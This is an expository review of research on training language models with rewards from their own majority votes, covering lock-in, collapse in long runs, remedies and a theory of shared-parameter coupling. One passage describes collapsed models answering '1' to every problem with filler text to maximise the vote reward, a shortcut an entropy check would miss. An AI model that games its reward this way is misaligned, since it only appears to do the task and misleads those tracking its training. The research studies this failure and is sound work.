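The forecasts ranked the races well, but their probabilities were too confident for the two small models and too cautious for the larger one. Judging by the measured errors, a forecast of 90% meant a true chance of about 86% for the smaller Qwen model and about 97% for the larger one. Lock-in took only about half the predicted number of steps for Llama and two thirds for the smaller Qwen model. The kernel grew during training, but mostly after the race was over, so its growth affected the timing more than the winner.

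A third answer can also win once the answers share parameters. Hwang and colleagues constructed a case with two leaders at 30%, a third answer at 25% and a fourth at 15%. The third answer won 90% of the simulated runs, because under that kernel the fourth answer's losses pushed the third one up. The formula doesn't work for such cases, but a check before training can flag them. In the MMLU-Pro tests, the check flagged between 0.5% and 14% of the runs, depending on the model and optimiser. Among the flagged runs with at least three closely matched answer letters, a letter other than the two leaders won between 31% and 61% of the time, close to the simulation's predictions.

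### Up to 64 questions at once

Hwang and colleagues also trained on sets of 2 to 64 questions, with all the questions in a set updating the same parameters at every step. In the sets of 64, the initial leader won on 68% of the questions, compared with a forecast of 67%. When they trained on the same questions separately, it won on 83%. Sharing the parameters therefore nearly doubled how often the initial leader lost, from 17% to 32%.

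A question's own votes accounted for 80% of the push on its gap in a set of two questions, but only 8% in a set of 64, so forecasts have to include the other questions. In the sets of 16 and 64, simulating the whole set gave a Brier score of 0.083 (lower is better), compared with about 0.169 for simulating each question alone.

This is direct evidence that updates for other questions can change which answer wins, which the experiments on mathematics problems could only suggest. The effect may be even stronger for mathematics problems, because Wilson and colleagues, using a different measure, found that a problem's own contribution was even smaller. Questions trained as a set also settled on the same letter more often than when trained alone, which may be a mild form of the collective collapse that Ding describes.

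### What the forecasts leave out

The biggest limitation is that the models had to answer with one token, without reasoning first. Reasoning helps considerably on these questions. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports that working step by step raised GPT-4o's score on the benchmark by 19.1% over answering directly. When a model writes out a solution, many different responses can lead to the same answer, so no single logit represents it. An experimenter also couldn't list in advance the possible answers to an open-ended mathematics problem. Hwang and colleagues leave long reasoning and free-form answers as open problems.

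Their training was also simpler than usual, with no KL penalty and none of the clipping that many algorithms use to limit the size of an update. They ran it in 32-bit precision because rounding errors in bfloat16, a less precise format common in training, were several times larger than the step at typical settings.

The formula is also mainly useful for near-ties. When one answer starts far ahead and the spillover is small, the formula correctly gives the others almost no chance, but an experimenter could guess that without it. Early luck and side effects from other updates probably also decide near-ties in long-form training. The MMLU-Pro results don't show how common near-ties are in that setting, or whether anyone could predict them.

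### When the right answer starts second

The smaller Qwen model had 113 questions on which the leader was wrong and the runner-up was right. The right answer still won some of the races:

| Votes per step | Right runner-up won | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| 16 | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| 32 | 11.8% | 11.1% |

A model that starts with a wrong majority therefore doesn't always lock in a wrong answer. But the right answer won less often with more votes per step, as the simpler formula also suggests. On these questions, the right answer won partly because of noise in the vote.

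A correct answer with a narrow lead can also lose to a wrong one. With separate logits, a correct leader loses exactly as often as a wrong leader with the same head start. Spillover can favour either answer, regardless of which is correct.

Whether this noise helps or hurts overall depends on how often the leader is right. Suppose that on 100 close questions the leader is right 40 times and the runner-up 30 times, and that the runner-up wins 30% of the time. The model would then lock in about 37 correct answers (28 from leaders and 9 from runners-up), compared with 40 if the leader always won. Eliminating the noise would gain those three answers on average, but the model could no longer settle on the correct answer to any of the 30 questions where the runner-up is right.

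Hwang and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to find questions whose outcome is still uncertain, so that an experimenter can apply a limited number of correct labels to them. When the top two answers are close, a label could make the right one win, whether it starts first or second. However, this method would leave out questions on which a wrong answer starts far ahead, because their outcome is hardly in doubt.

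## Long runs on 17,000 contest problems

The model's answer to a question becomes fixed when training repeats the question often enough for each vote to build on the last. In a short run on a large training set, a question may come up only once or twice. Wilson and colleagues found that in such runs, training on majority answers raised single-response accuracy almost as much as training on an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues trained for much longer. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with the answer key, but on the largest training set the model later stopped solving problems altogether.

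### Three training sets

Shafayat and colleagues published their runs in May 2025 and revised the paper that October. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three datasets: 12,000 problems from MATH, the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and DAPO with duplicates removed. Each training step used 16 questions, with 32 rollouts per question and a limit of 3,072 tokens per response. For comparison, they also trained the same model on the true answers to each set. They tested all the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, with 32 responses per problem.

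The early curves for majority-vote and answer-key training were close on all three sets, but the later results differed. A second base model, the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, followed a similar pattern:

| Training set | Steps per pass | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 750 | About as good as the answer key | Stable |
| AIME, 1983–2023 | Under 80 | As good as the answer key, or better, over ten passes | Mixed |
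| DAPO | About 1,090 | Peaked at about 400–600 steps, then collapsed | Collapsed |

At its peak on DAPO, the 7B model had reached about 75% of the accuracy that answer-key training eventually reached.

By then the model had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 questions, roughly half the set, without repeating any. Repeated votes on the same question therefore can't explain why accuracy stopped rising. The harm must have come from each update changing the model's answers to other questions. This is the clearest case so far of a collapse without lock-in on individual training questions.

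The AIME set is small, so ten passes over it take fewer than 800 steps, not far past the point where accuracy peaked on DAPO. The run may have ended too early to show a decline.

### What happened at the turn

Accuracy on DAPO fell suddenly, while the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the base model jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question Shafayat and colleagues show with a few meaningless words or symbols and a boxed 1. One whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed answer.

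Entropy also rose steeply. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the tokens before it can be almost random as long as the answer is always 1. An experimenter who relied on low entropy as the sign of collapse would have missed this one.

The majority-vote reward favours this change. Suppose a model answers a new question correctly in 60% of its responses. Its average reward is 0.6, whether the label comes from the vote or the answer key. If it switches to always answering 1, its average reward rises to 1.0 under the vote but falls to 0 under the answer key, unless the correct answer is 1. There are many other ways to get the maximum reward from the vote, including solving every question correctly, but always answering 1 also works on questions the model can't solve.

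Strictly, this is true only of the reward from the vote. Shafayat and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty from that reward, which grows as the policy moves away from the base model. The penalty was evidently too weak to outweigh the gain from perfect agreement.

A simple calculation suggests why the change might be abrupt. Suppose that a fraction h of the responses to every question ignore the question and answer 1. The rest are distributed as before, and the most common of the model's ordinary answers has a share s of them. With enough rollouts, the shortcut wins the vote when h exceeds s(1 − h), or:

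h > s / (1 + s)

The shortcut needs only 13% of the responses to win on a hard question with scattered answers, where s is 15%, but 44% on a question where s is 80%. Training would therefore reward the shortcut first on the hardest questions. Because the model uses the same parameters for all the questions, the shortcut would then become more common everywhere and begin to win on easier ones. This doesn't explain how the shortcut reaches 13%, and nobody has measured h in these runs. But it fits the conjecture of Shafayat and colleagues that harder training sets lead to earlier collapse because becoming consistent is easier for the model than solving the problems.

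### Stopping early, freezing the labels and choosing easier questions

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies on DAPO. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked. To find the peak, they held out 1% of the set, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to track accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this sample and on the other test sets, so stopping there gave close to the best result on all of them.

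This takes much less work than answering all 17,000 questions, but it does require an answer key for the sample. All the test sets were also contest mathematics. Scores in another subject might peak at a different point, since Zuo and colleagues saw a small loss on science questions while mathematics scores were rising. Stopping early also gives up the further improvement that an answer key would have brought.

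The second remedy was to take a majority vote from the base model before training and keep those labels throughout. Training became much more stable and performed comparably to training with fresh votes. The shortcut no longer works because the labels are fixed. If the stored label is 12, a rollout that answers 1 gets no reward, however many others agree with it.

But frozen labels don't correct wrong majorities, so the remedy addresses collapse and leaves lock-in alone.

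Frozen labels don't guarantee stability either. In He and colleagues' test with 1,024 fixed labels, accuracy fell to zero, but they also reused the same rollouts throughout. Old rollouts don't contain the model's new mistakes, so training can't penalise them. This may be why the two experiments ended so differently.

The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues chose these problems either by how often the base model solved them, which requires the answers, or by the majority share, which doesn't. Either way, the model made three passes without collapsing and performed nearly as well as one trained with the answer key on all of DAPO. Three passes over a third of the problems take as many steps as one pass over the full set, so the comparison with the collapsed run is fair in the number of steps.

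Training on the same third of the problems also prevented collapse in Qwen3-14B-Base, although Shafayat and colleagues had selected those problems using the smaller model. The subset's size alone is unlikely to explain this, because He and colleagues saw collapse on both smaller and larger random subsets of DAPO.

Easy questions may have kept the model stable partly by bringing training almost to a halt. The training curves show that the majority-vote reward soon rose to about 0.9 and stayed there. With so much agreement, the model had little left to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this is why it didn't learn the shortcut, and they accept that it might still do so in a longer run.

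The October revision emphasizes these remedies less. It adds experiments on synthetic reasoning tasks and reports that, before the collapse, the model also became better at producing labels for the next round of training. But the revised abstract describes the eventual collapse as "sudden and complete" and calls for research into feedback that could sustain longer training.

### The 2026 repetition

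He and colleagues repeated the DAPO experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to see whether better settings would prevent the fall. They used GRPO with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. Each step had 512 rollouts, as in the earlier runs, but covered four times as many questions. One pass through the problems took about 270 steps.

Again the majority vote did as well as the answer key at first, and sometimes better. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and the scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell. They changed four settings one at a time:

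| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 and 0.8 | Label accuracy became unstable |
| | 1.0 | Steady early gains and a later decline |
| | 1.2 | Stable for longer, but with a lower peak |
| Mini-batch size | 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| | 16 and 32 | More stable as the size increased |
| | 64 | Most stable |
| KL penalty | β = 0.005, compared with none | Collapse about 40 steps later, with more variation |
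| Rollouts per question | 4 and 8 | Stable for the full pass |
| | 16 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| | 32 | Collapse within 180 steps |

Finally, they combined the settings that had helped and trained for longer. The model still collapsed, at around 1,000 steps, or nearly four passes.

A mini-batch is the part of each batch that the algorithm uses for one parameter update. A mini-batch size of 64 gives one update per step, while a size of 1 gives 64, and all but the first of those use responses from a slightly older version of the model. He and colleagues blame this delay for the faster collapse, because the rewards no longer match the model being trained. But 20 steps with a mini-batch size of 1 contain 1,280 updates, more than the extended run had made when it collapsed, so some of the apparent speed may just come from counting steps instead of updates.

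They attribute the effect of more rollouts to a stronger majority signal. In their formula, however, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor for any number of rollouts. A more likely reason is that small groups of rollouts are more often unanimous and so produce no update. If an answer has a 90% probability, eight rollouts all agree on it 43% of the time, but 32 all agree only 3% of the time. Larger groups therefore keep pushing the model towards the majority answer after smaller ones have mostly stopped.

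Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) also studied long runs of self-supervised reinforcement learning, but found that more rollouts delayed the collapse instead of hastening it. More rollouts make a weaker answer less likely to win by chance, so they could help in one setup and hurt in another. Adding rollouts didn't prevent the collapse in either study.

The KL penalty was tested at only one strength, β = 0.005. This is so weak that it hardly limits how far a wrong answer's probability can rise, as the single-problem calculation showed. A much stronger penalty might prevent collapse, but it would probably also reduce the early gains by keeping the model close to its starting point.

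### Does "inevitable" follow?

He et al. argue that eventual collapse is inevitable once a model's confidence no longer matches its correctness, and conclude that this is a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. The extended run is good evidence that ordinary tuning would not have prevented this model's collapse on DAPO, but the experiments don't establish that the limit is fundamental.

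Most of the sweeps used one small model and made a single pass over one training set. They did not vary the learning rate or the source of the labels. A lower learning rate might only have postponed the collapse, but freezing the labels stabilised the runs by Shafayat and colleagues. The paper itself reports that very small training sets avoid collapse, so its conclusion can apply only to larger ones.

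Its wording is also somewhat inconsistent. The same sentence states that "nearly all" settings eventually degraded and that they differed only in when they collapsed, not whether. One exception was self-certainty, a reward for token distributions far from uniform, which did not collapse in the tests with a KL penalty. But it brought little improvement, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that the same reward led to collapse in every setting it covers.

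That paper also reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under prolonged training with majority voting, on both mathematics and science questions, while the other models failed. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, gained on science at first and collapsed after 500 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B might still have failed with longer training, but these results make it hard to attribute collapse within a fixed training period to the method alone.

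Theory doesn't settle whether training will lead a model to answer 1 to everything. The sharpening theorem describes a model that instead always gives its initial majority answer to each question. Such a model would usually score at least as well as the base model, because majority answers tend to be more accurate than single responses. Answering 1 to everything would earn the same reward as solving every problem correctly, so the reward permits the constant answer but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

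In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues still described the question of when label-free training works as unsettled. Long runs on a large, difficult problem set can be expected to collapse when the labels come from the current model's own votes, but it is not known whether every such run must.

### What the early gains may consist of

Some of the early improvement is ordinary sharpening. Shafayat and colleagues found that the base model's majority answers were more accurate than its single responses on three of their test sets, and sharpening can close that gap. After test-time training, the majority vote over 32 responses was also somewhat more accurate than the base model's vote, with larger gains on larger test sets. The model therefore improved slightly more than sharpening alone would allow.

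Another part may have little to do with mathematics. In June 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed that early gains in label-free training come from learning the expected output format. In their account, training later suppresses the uncertain transitional words that help a model reason, and its performance declines. Format-following can therefore keep improving, or stay good, after the reasoning starts to get worse.

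Zhang and colleagues tested rewards for confidence, so their findings don't apply directly to majority voting. A confidence reward can make a model repeat itself or write very short responses, because it acts on individual tokens rather than the final answer. In a comparison by He and colleagues, performance declined more slowly with majority voting than with most confidence rewards, and response length didn't change in the most obvious ways seen with those rewards.

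The majority-vote runs still show signs of format learning. In the examples from Shafayat and colleagues, some of the base model's responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. A model that learned to finish in time would score higher without becoming any better at mathematics. After the collapse, the model could no longer solve the problems and its responses contained no reasoning, but they still ended with a properly boxed answer.

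The part about transitional words is less certain. He and colleagues object that base models start with higher entropy than fine-tuned versions from the same families, yet perform worse and collapse sooner. If high entropy helped reasoning, they argue, the base models should do better. This weakens the case for using entropy to compare models. But the models they compared also differ in what they had already learned, so removing uncertainty from a single model could still harm its reasoning.

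Under both explanations, early gains would reveal little about the later fall. A model can learn to finish its responses, or to give its majority answer more often, whether or not it will eventually find the shortcut. In the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, early accuracy kept pace with answer-key training on both MATH and DAPO, but accuracy later collapsed on DAPO and held up on MATH. The size of the early gain showed that the model's votes contained useful information at that stage, but not whether or when that would change.

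## From 32 to 16,384 training problems

In long runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on some training sets but not on others. Those sets differed in both difficulty and size, so the runs can't show how much size matters. He et al. varied only the size. Their model didn't collapse when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it always did on sets of 512 or more.

### The same 600 steps on every set

Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on a random subset of DAPO. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems, so problems in the larger subsets were repeated fewer times.

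| Problems in the set | Passes over the set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

When the three smallest sizes were repeated with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did. For this model and these settings, the threshold for collapse lies between 128 and 512 problems.

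In the 32-problem run, the model trained on every problem 600 times. For almost all of the problems, its repeated answers soon matched, and its true accuracy on them stayed high. If repeated votes on the same mistakes caused collapse, this run should have failed first.

He et al. suggest that a small training set leads to local overfitting, in which the model learns isolated facts about a few problems and otherwise changes little. As evidence, they report a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512.

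This is rather weak support. Their formula describes whole responses, but the reported figure is probably an average per token. If a model goes from giving an answer half the time to every time, the divergence over whole responses is at least ln 2, or 0.69. They also measured the divergence on the training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model changed elsewhere. The larger value for 512 problems could be a result of the collapse instead of its cause.

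A simpler possibility is that a small set soon stops changing the model. Once the model's sampled answers agree on each of the 32 problems, the remaining training steps have almost no effect. A large set keeps providing problems on which the answers still differ, and training on each of them changes the shared parameters.

He and colleagues also made one pass over each of four complete training sets, with about 8,000, 17,000, 40,000 and 56,000 problems. Only the runs on the two largest sets showed a clear decline. But at their usual 64 problems per step, a pass takes about 125 steps on the smallest set and 875 on the largest, so longer training could explain the decline just as well as the number of problems.

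### Forty AMC problems

Zuo and colleagues distinguish test-time training from training on a large set of unlabelled outside questions. The size threshold matters mostly for training on outside questions, because test sets tend to be small.

He and colleagues trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and on all of DAPO, with 40 problems per step in both runs. On AMC, the majority-vote reward and the true accuracy both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy also improved on AIME 2024, which the model wasn't training on. In the DAPO run, accuracy rose and then fell, as before.

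They conclude that test-time training is a safe use of the method. It seems safer, but AMC and DAPO differ in difficulty as well as size. A small training set also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ended with no correct answers after training on just 30 AIME 2025 problems.

Their paper also includes evidence that test-time training can do more than sharpen. After training, 68.1% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single responses were correct, while the base model's majority vote over 1,024 responses was correct on 50.8% of problems. For the 1.5B version, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. He and colleagues label these as AIME 2024 scores, but they are almost certainly AMC scores, because Zuo and colleagues reported 40.2% for the larger model on AIME 2024, and 48.9% is the AMC score Liao and colleagues reported for the smaller model.

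### Thirty-two problems with a wrong majority

The small random sets contained many problems whose majority answer was right, which might have kept the model stable. He and colleagues therefore built a set with almost none. They sampled 64 responses from the base model to each DAPO problem and looked for those where the most frequent answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. They then trained on 32 of these problems with the same settings as before.

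Each vote in training used only eight responses, so a correct answer could still win by luck. One or two of the pseudo-labels were correct at a few early steps, but none were after step 100. The majority share kept rising, so the model was settling on a wrong answer to every problem in its training set.

Yet it didn't collapse. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved while label accuracy on the training problems was zero.

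This run locked in wrong answers without collapsing across questions, so wrong majorities alone did not cause collapse. The run on 16,384 problems did collapse, even though it repeated hardly any questions.

The reason accuracy improved is less clear. Lucky hits can't have helped for long, because reward accuracy on a mislabelled problem falls towards zero as the wrong answer wins more of the vote. The model may have become more decisive in general, or better at finishing its responses, as in the experiments on single problems. He and colleagues don't report a control run with random rewards on the same 32 problems, so the experiment is better evidence that the wrong labels did little harm than that they helped.

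### Each problem slows down, but the shared push doesn't

A theory that treats each problem separately can't explain why the number of problems matters. Ding proposes that it matters because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. If a change to the model moves all its answers in the same direction, every training problem contributes to that change, while each problem's own answer gets only a small share of the training.

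In the simplest version of the theory, every problem has two possible answers, yes and no. Let p be the probability that the model answers yes, and z its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each majority vote is taken over three rollouts.

Only a 2–1 vote produces an update. Each winning rollout then has an advantage of 1/3 and the losing one has −2/3. A yes with advantage A pushes the logit by A(1 − p), and a no pushes it by −Ap. If yes wins, the average over the three rollouts is:

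⅓ × [2 × ⅓(1 − p) + ⅔p] = 2/9

If no wins, the push is −2/9. Yes wins 2–1 with probability 3p²(1 − p), and no wins 2–1 with probability 3p(1 − p)². The average push is therefore:

2/9 × [3p²(1 − p) − 3p(1 − p)²] = ⅔ p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor of ⅔ affects only the speed. It becomes 1 if the mean reward isn't subtracted and about 1.41 under GRPO. Ding uses the version with a factor of 1 and calls it the drift:

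F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

To connect the problems, Ding splits each logit into two parts:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for a certain format or a certain number. The coupling λ measures how strongly v affects the answers.

With N problems in the training set, each problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the training, so its logit sharpens at a rate of F/N. Every problem trains the shared parameter v, and v moves all the logits at a rate of λ² times the average drift, regardless of N. The factor is λ² because the coupling λ applies once when the problems move v and again when v moves the logits.

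### When a shared push grows

Suppose half the problems lean towards yes with a logit of 0.5 (a probability of 62%) and half lean equally towards no. Their drifts of +0.058 and −0.058 cancel, so v doesn't move.

Now suppose that chance variation in the votes shifts every logit by 0.1 towards yes. The problems leaning towards yes are at 0.6, and their drift rises to 0.067. Those leaning towards no are at −0.4, and their drift weakens to −0.047. The two drifts no longer cancel, and the difference pushes every problem further towards yes.

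The same shift has the opposite effect on a confident model. If the logits start at +2 and −2 (88% for the preferred answer), the drifts after the shift are +0.076 and −0.084. The drift towards no is now larger, which reduces the shift.

The boundary is where the drift stops rising with the logit. With q = p − ½, the drift is q/2 − 2q³, which peaks when 6q² = ½, or q ≈ 0.289. A shared shift therefore grows while p is between 21% and 79%, or logits between −1.317 and 1.317. The model is unstable in this range because it does not yet strongly favor either answer.

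Training pushes each problem out of the range as the model becomes more certain. Whether the model collapses depends on how much the shared shift grows before then. Let a be the size of the problems' logits and w the shared shift. Apart from the step size, their rates of change are:

rate of a = F(a)/N

rate of w = λ² F′(a) w

F′ is the slope of the drift. Dividing the second rate by the first removes time from the equations. Adding up the growth from the starting value of a to the edge of the range gives:

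ln(final w / initial w) = λ² N ln(F\*/F(a))

F\* is the drift at the edge, about 0.096. If sampling noise gives the shared shift an initial size δ, it becomes large enough to flip the minority's answers when it reaches about 1. This happens at a critical number of problems:

N꜀ ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F\*/F(a)))

For a starting logit of 0.5, F(a) is 0.0576 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514. With seed noise of 0.01, the numerator is ln(100), or 4.61. A coupling of 0.3 gives a threshold of 4.61/(0.09 × 0.514), or about 100 problems, and a coupling of 0.1 gives about 900. The threshold rises ninefold when the coupling falls to a third because a weaker shared push needs more problems to grow.

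The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answers are right. Training on a small set can therefore stay stable even when all of them are wrong, as in the 32-problem experiment, and training on a large set can collapse even when most of them are right.

### The simulations

Ding simulated this model with real sampling, votes and batches. At the start, the majority answer was right on 80% of the problems, and yes and no were exactly balanced. A run counted as collapsed if more than three quarters of the problems ended with the same answer. In collapsed runs, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

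The chance of collapse rose from zero to one as the number of problems grew three- or fourfold. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings ended differently because of luck in roughly the first 100 passes. Early votes similarly decide which answer wins when the answers to a single question are nearly tied.

The table compares the size the formula predicts for seed noise of 0.01 with the size at which half the simulated runs collapsed. Every problem started with a logit of 0.5.

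| Coupling | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 114 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 896 | 536 |
| 0.035 | 7,315 | 5,750 |

The formula predicts the scaling about right but overestimates the threshold. One reason is that the shared shift can flip answers before it reaches 1. The real seed noise also isn't fixed at 0.01. Ding estimates it at about 0.02 for a coupling of 0.1, and it grows with the coupling. The theory can't give the constant precisely, so it has to come from the simulations, where collapse begins when λ²N ln(F\*/F(a)) reaches about 2.6.

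With that constant, the theory also predicts the effect of confidence well. At a coupling of 0.1, raising the starting logit from 0.15 to 1.1 raised the threshold from 189 problems to 8,740. When every problem started outside the unstable range, at a logit of 1.4 or more, no answer flipped in any of the 288 runs, some of which were ten times the usual length.

This could explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on the easiest third of DAPO, though training may simply have stalled there. Local overfitting can't easily explain the lack of collapse, because the set had nearly 6,000 problems. Confidence may also have contributed to the 32-problem result, since He and colleagues chose problems on which the model already favoured one wrong answer.

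Some changes to the training mattered less. Increasing the batch from 8 to 128 problems only about doubled the threshold. Increasing the rollouts per vote from three to 16 raised it from about 550 problems to 1,560. In the long DAPO runs, however, 16 or 32 rollouts led to earlier collapse than eight. The threshold measures how many problems are needed for collapse, while the DAPO runs show how soon it happens, so more rollouts could raise the threshold and still speed up collapse on a training set far above it.

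Ding also added the coupling mentioned earlier, through which sharpening one problem sharpens the others. This protects against collapse because the problems leave the unstable range sooner. With a shared coupling of 0.1, setting this protective coupling to 0.05 or more prevented collapse for training sets of every size up to 32,768 problems.

### A small Transformer

The simulations included the shared parameter by design. To test the idea in a neural network, Ding trained small two-layer Transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. After brief training with correct answers, the networks were between 82% and 92% accurate. Ding then continued with majority-vote training on 16 to 2,048 problems.

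Like the language models, the ordinary networks collapsed more often when trained on more problems. In one group, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which made the networks less certain at the start, also made collapse more common.

To remove the shared direction, Ding ran the network on each input twice, the second time with the input's two halves swapped, and subtracted the second output from the first. This cancelled any change that raised both outputs equally. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding a single adjustable number to every output. The strength in the table is this number's effect relative to the average effect of an update on a problem's own logit.

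| Network | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 190 of 252 |
| Shared direction removed | 0 of 168 |
| Restored at strength 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| Restored at strength 1 or 3 | 335 of 336 |

Swapping the halves of an input always reverses this network's answer, so it can't answer yes to everything, which makes the zero less impressive than it looks. The restored runs are more informative because the added number made a constant answer possible again without requiring one. Once the coupling was strong enough, training almost always produced one.

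Preventing a constant answer didn't always preserve accuracy. Ding gave one ordinary network a bonus for keeping yes and no balanced across each batch. When the bonus was strong enough, none of 24 runs ended up giving nearly every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The network had become confident in a rule that balanced yes and no but was unrelated to the task. Other directions shared by many problems had apparently come to determine its answers, so varied answers don't prove that a model has avoided collapse.

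### Forecasts no better than always predicting collapse

Like Hwang and colleagues, Ding used each network's kernel before majority-vote training to make forecasts, in this case of which runs would collapse. Ding estimated the shared and protective couplings from the kernel, put them into the simulation and ran it 24 times for each network and training-set size.

The forecasts ranked the runs well. When one run collapsed and another didn't, the collapsed run had the higher forecast risk 87% of the time. But much of this success came from correctly forecasting low risk for networks without a shared direction.

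As yes-or-no predictions, the forecasts were no better than always predicting collapse. They matched what most runs did in 71% of the 154 combinations of network and training-set size, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. The average predicted risk of collapse was 46%, but 71% of runs collapsed. One network started with almost no problems in the unstable range, so the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared shift, but 17 of its 42 runs still collapsed.

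The forecasts missed collapses partly because the kernel changes during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in a single pass, while the shared coupling only halved. The kernels of the ordinary networks changed much less, yet the forecasts missed many of their collapses too. Ding suspects that other shared directions and chance imbalances in small training sets contributed, but didn't separate their effects.

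### What remains untested in language models

Ding didn't test the theory on any pretrained language model. The theory can reproduce the threshold found by He and colleagues, but only because the coupling is free to vary. With a starting logit of 0.5 and the constant from the simulations, a coupling between 0.1 and 0.2 would put the threshold between 128 and 512 problems. Nobody has measured whether Qwen3-1.7B-Base has a coupling in that range. In simulations with Adam, a common optimiser for language models, the threshold was about nine times higher at the same coupling.

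In that model, Wilson and colleagues found that a small update for one problem changed the output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an update for a different problem did. Problems clearly influence one another strongly, but this ratio doesn't separate the shared coupling that drives collapse from the protective coupling that prevents it. In a short run with the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, they also found that the errors from wrong labels pointed in only weakly similar directions from step to step, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for updates from the answer key. This doesn't rule out Ding's explanation, in which the shared shift begins as noise and needs time to grow.

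A direct test would measure both couplings in a small pretrained model, predict the critical number of problems, and train on sets above and below it. It would also need to vary the model's starting confidence while keeping the number of problems fixed, since the theory predicts that a large set of confidently answered problems should be safe. Ding suggests applying the theory by training first on the problems a model is most certain about, or on small groups of problems at a time, but hasn't tried either.

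## Which base models hold out and which collapse

In Ding's theory, two models can train on the same problems and end up with different results because one starts out more certain of its answers. In experiments on the DAPO problems with the same majority-vote reward, a Llama model with eight billion parameters collapsed within 40 steps, while a Qwen model a fifth of its size kept improving. Two groups have studied what the models that avoid collapse have in common, and they reached different conclusions.

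### The same reward, different models

He and colleagues compared two base models with fine-tuned versions, which other developers had trained further on example responses.

| Model | Kind | Majority-vote training on DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuned | Reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Failed by step 40 |
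| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Fine-tuned | Improved at first, collapsed later |

DeepSeek trained the distilled Qwen model to imitate long solutions from its much larger R1 model. Scattered wrong answers can also produce a reward accuracy above 0.8, as they did on AIME 2024. But in an April 2026 talk, He and colleagues also said that this run improved steadily and that both Llama runs failed.

The Qwen base model also collapsed, only later, so their conclusion that Qwen models are fundamentally more stable goes too far. The two Qwen models also differ in more than fine-tuning. DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was pretrained on about a trillion extra tokens of mathematics. Either that pretraining or the solutions the distilled model learned to imitate could explain why it lasted.

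The results of a wider comparison of 11 models are hard to reduce to a rule. Among the Qwen models, the majority-vote reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for the mathematics-specialised and distilled ones, but reached 1.0 by step 180 for the ordinary base and instruction-tuned ones. All the Llama models collapsed, starting with the base model, followed by the mathematics-specialised ones, the fine-tuned one and finally the instruction-tuned one. Instruction tuning seemed to help Llama but not Qwen.

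In this comparison, smaller models stayed stable longer than larger ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics training outlasted the eight-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards. However, *Don't Peek at the Answer* reports that the larger Qwen3-14B-Base avoided an immediate collapse, although it declined late in training.

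### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues measured these differences with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. They designed it to help people choose a base model for ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. In their view, a model whose confidence tracks correctness will train on its own majority answers for longer before collapsing, and will learn more from true rewards.

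The 1% threshold marks the end of a collapse more than its beginning, since accuracy may have been falling long before a batch reaches it. Every reward on a correctly labelled question is right. With the default 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, one such question brings reward accuracy to at least 8/512, or 1.6%. A batch can fall below 1% only if every label in it is wrong and hardly any rollouts give a wrong answer other than the majority one.

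He et al. measured the collapse step for seven models from three families and compared it with each model's improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass over DAPO with true rewards. They also tested the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. This difference reflects how many problems a model can solve occasionally but not reliably.

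| Model | Collapse step | Gain from true rewards, in points | pass@256 minus pass@1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
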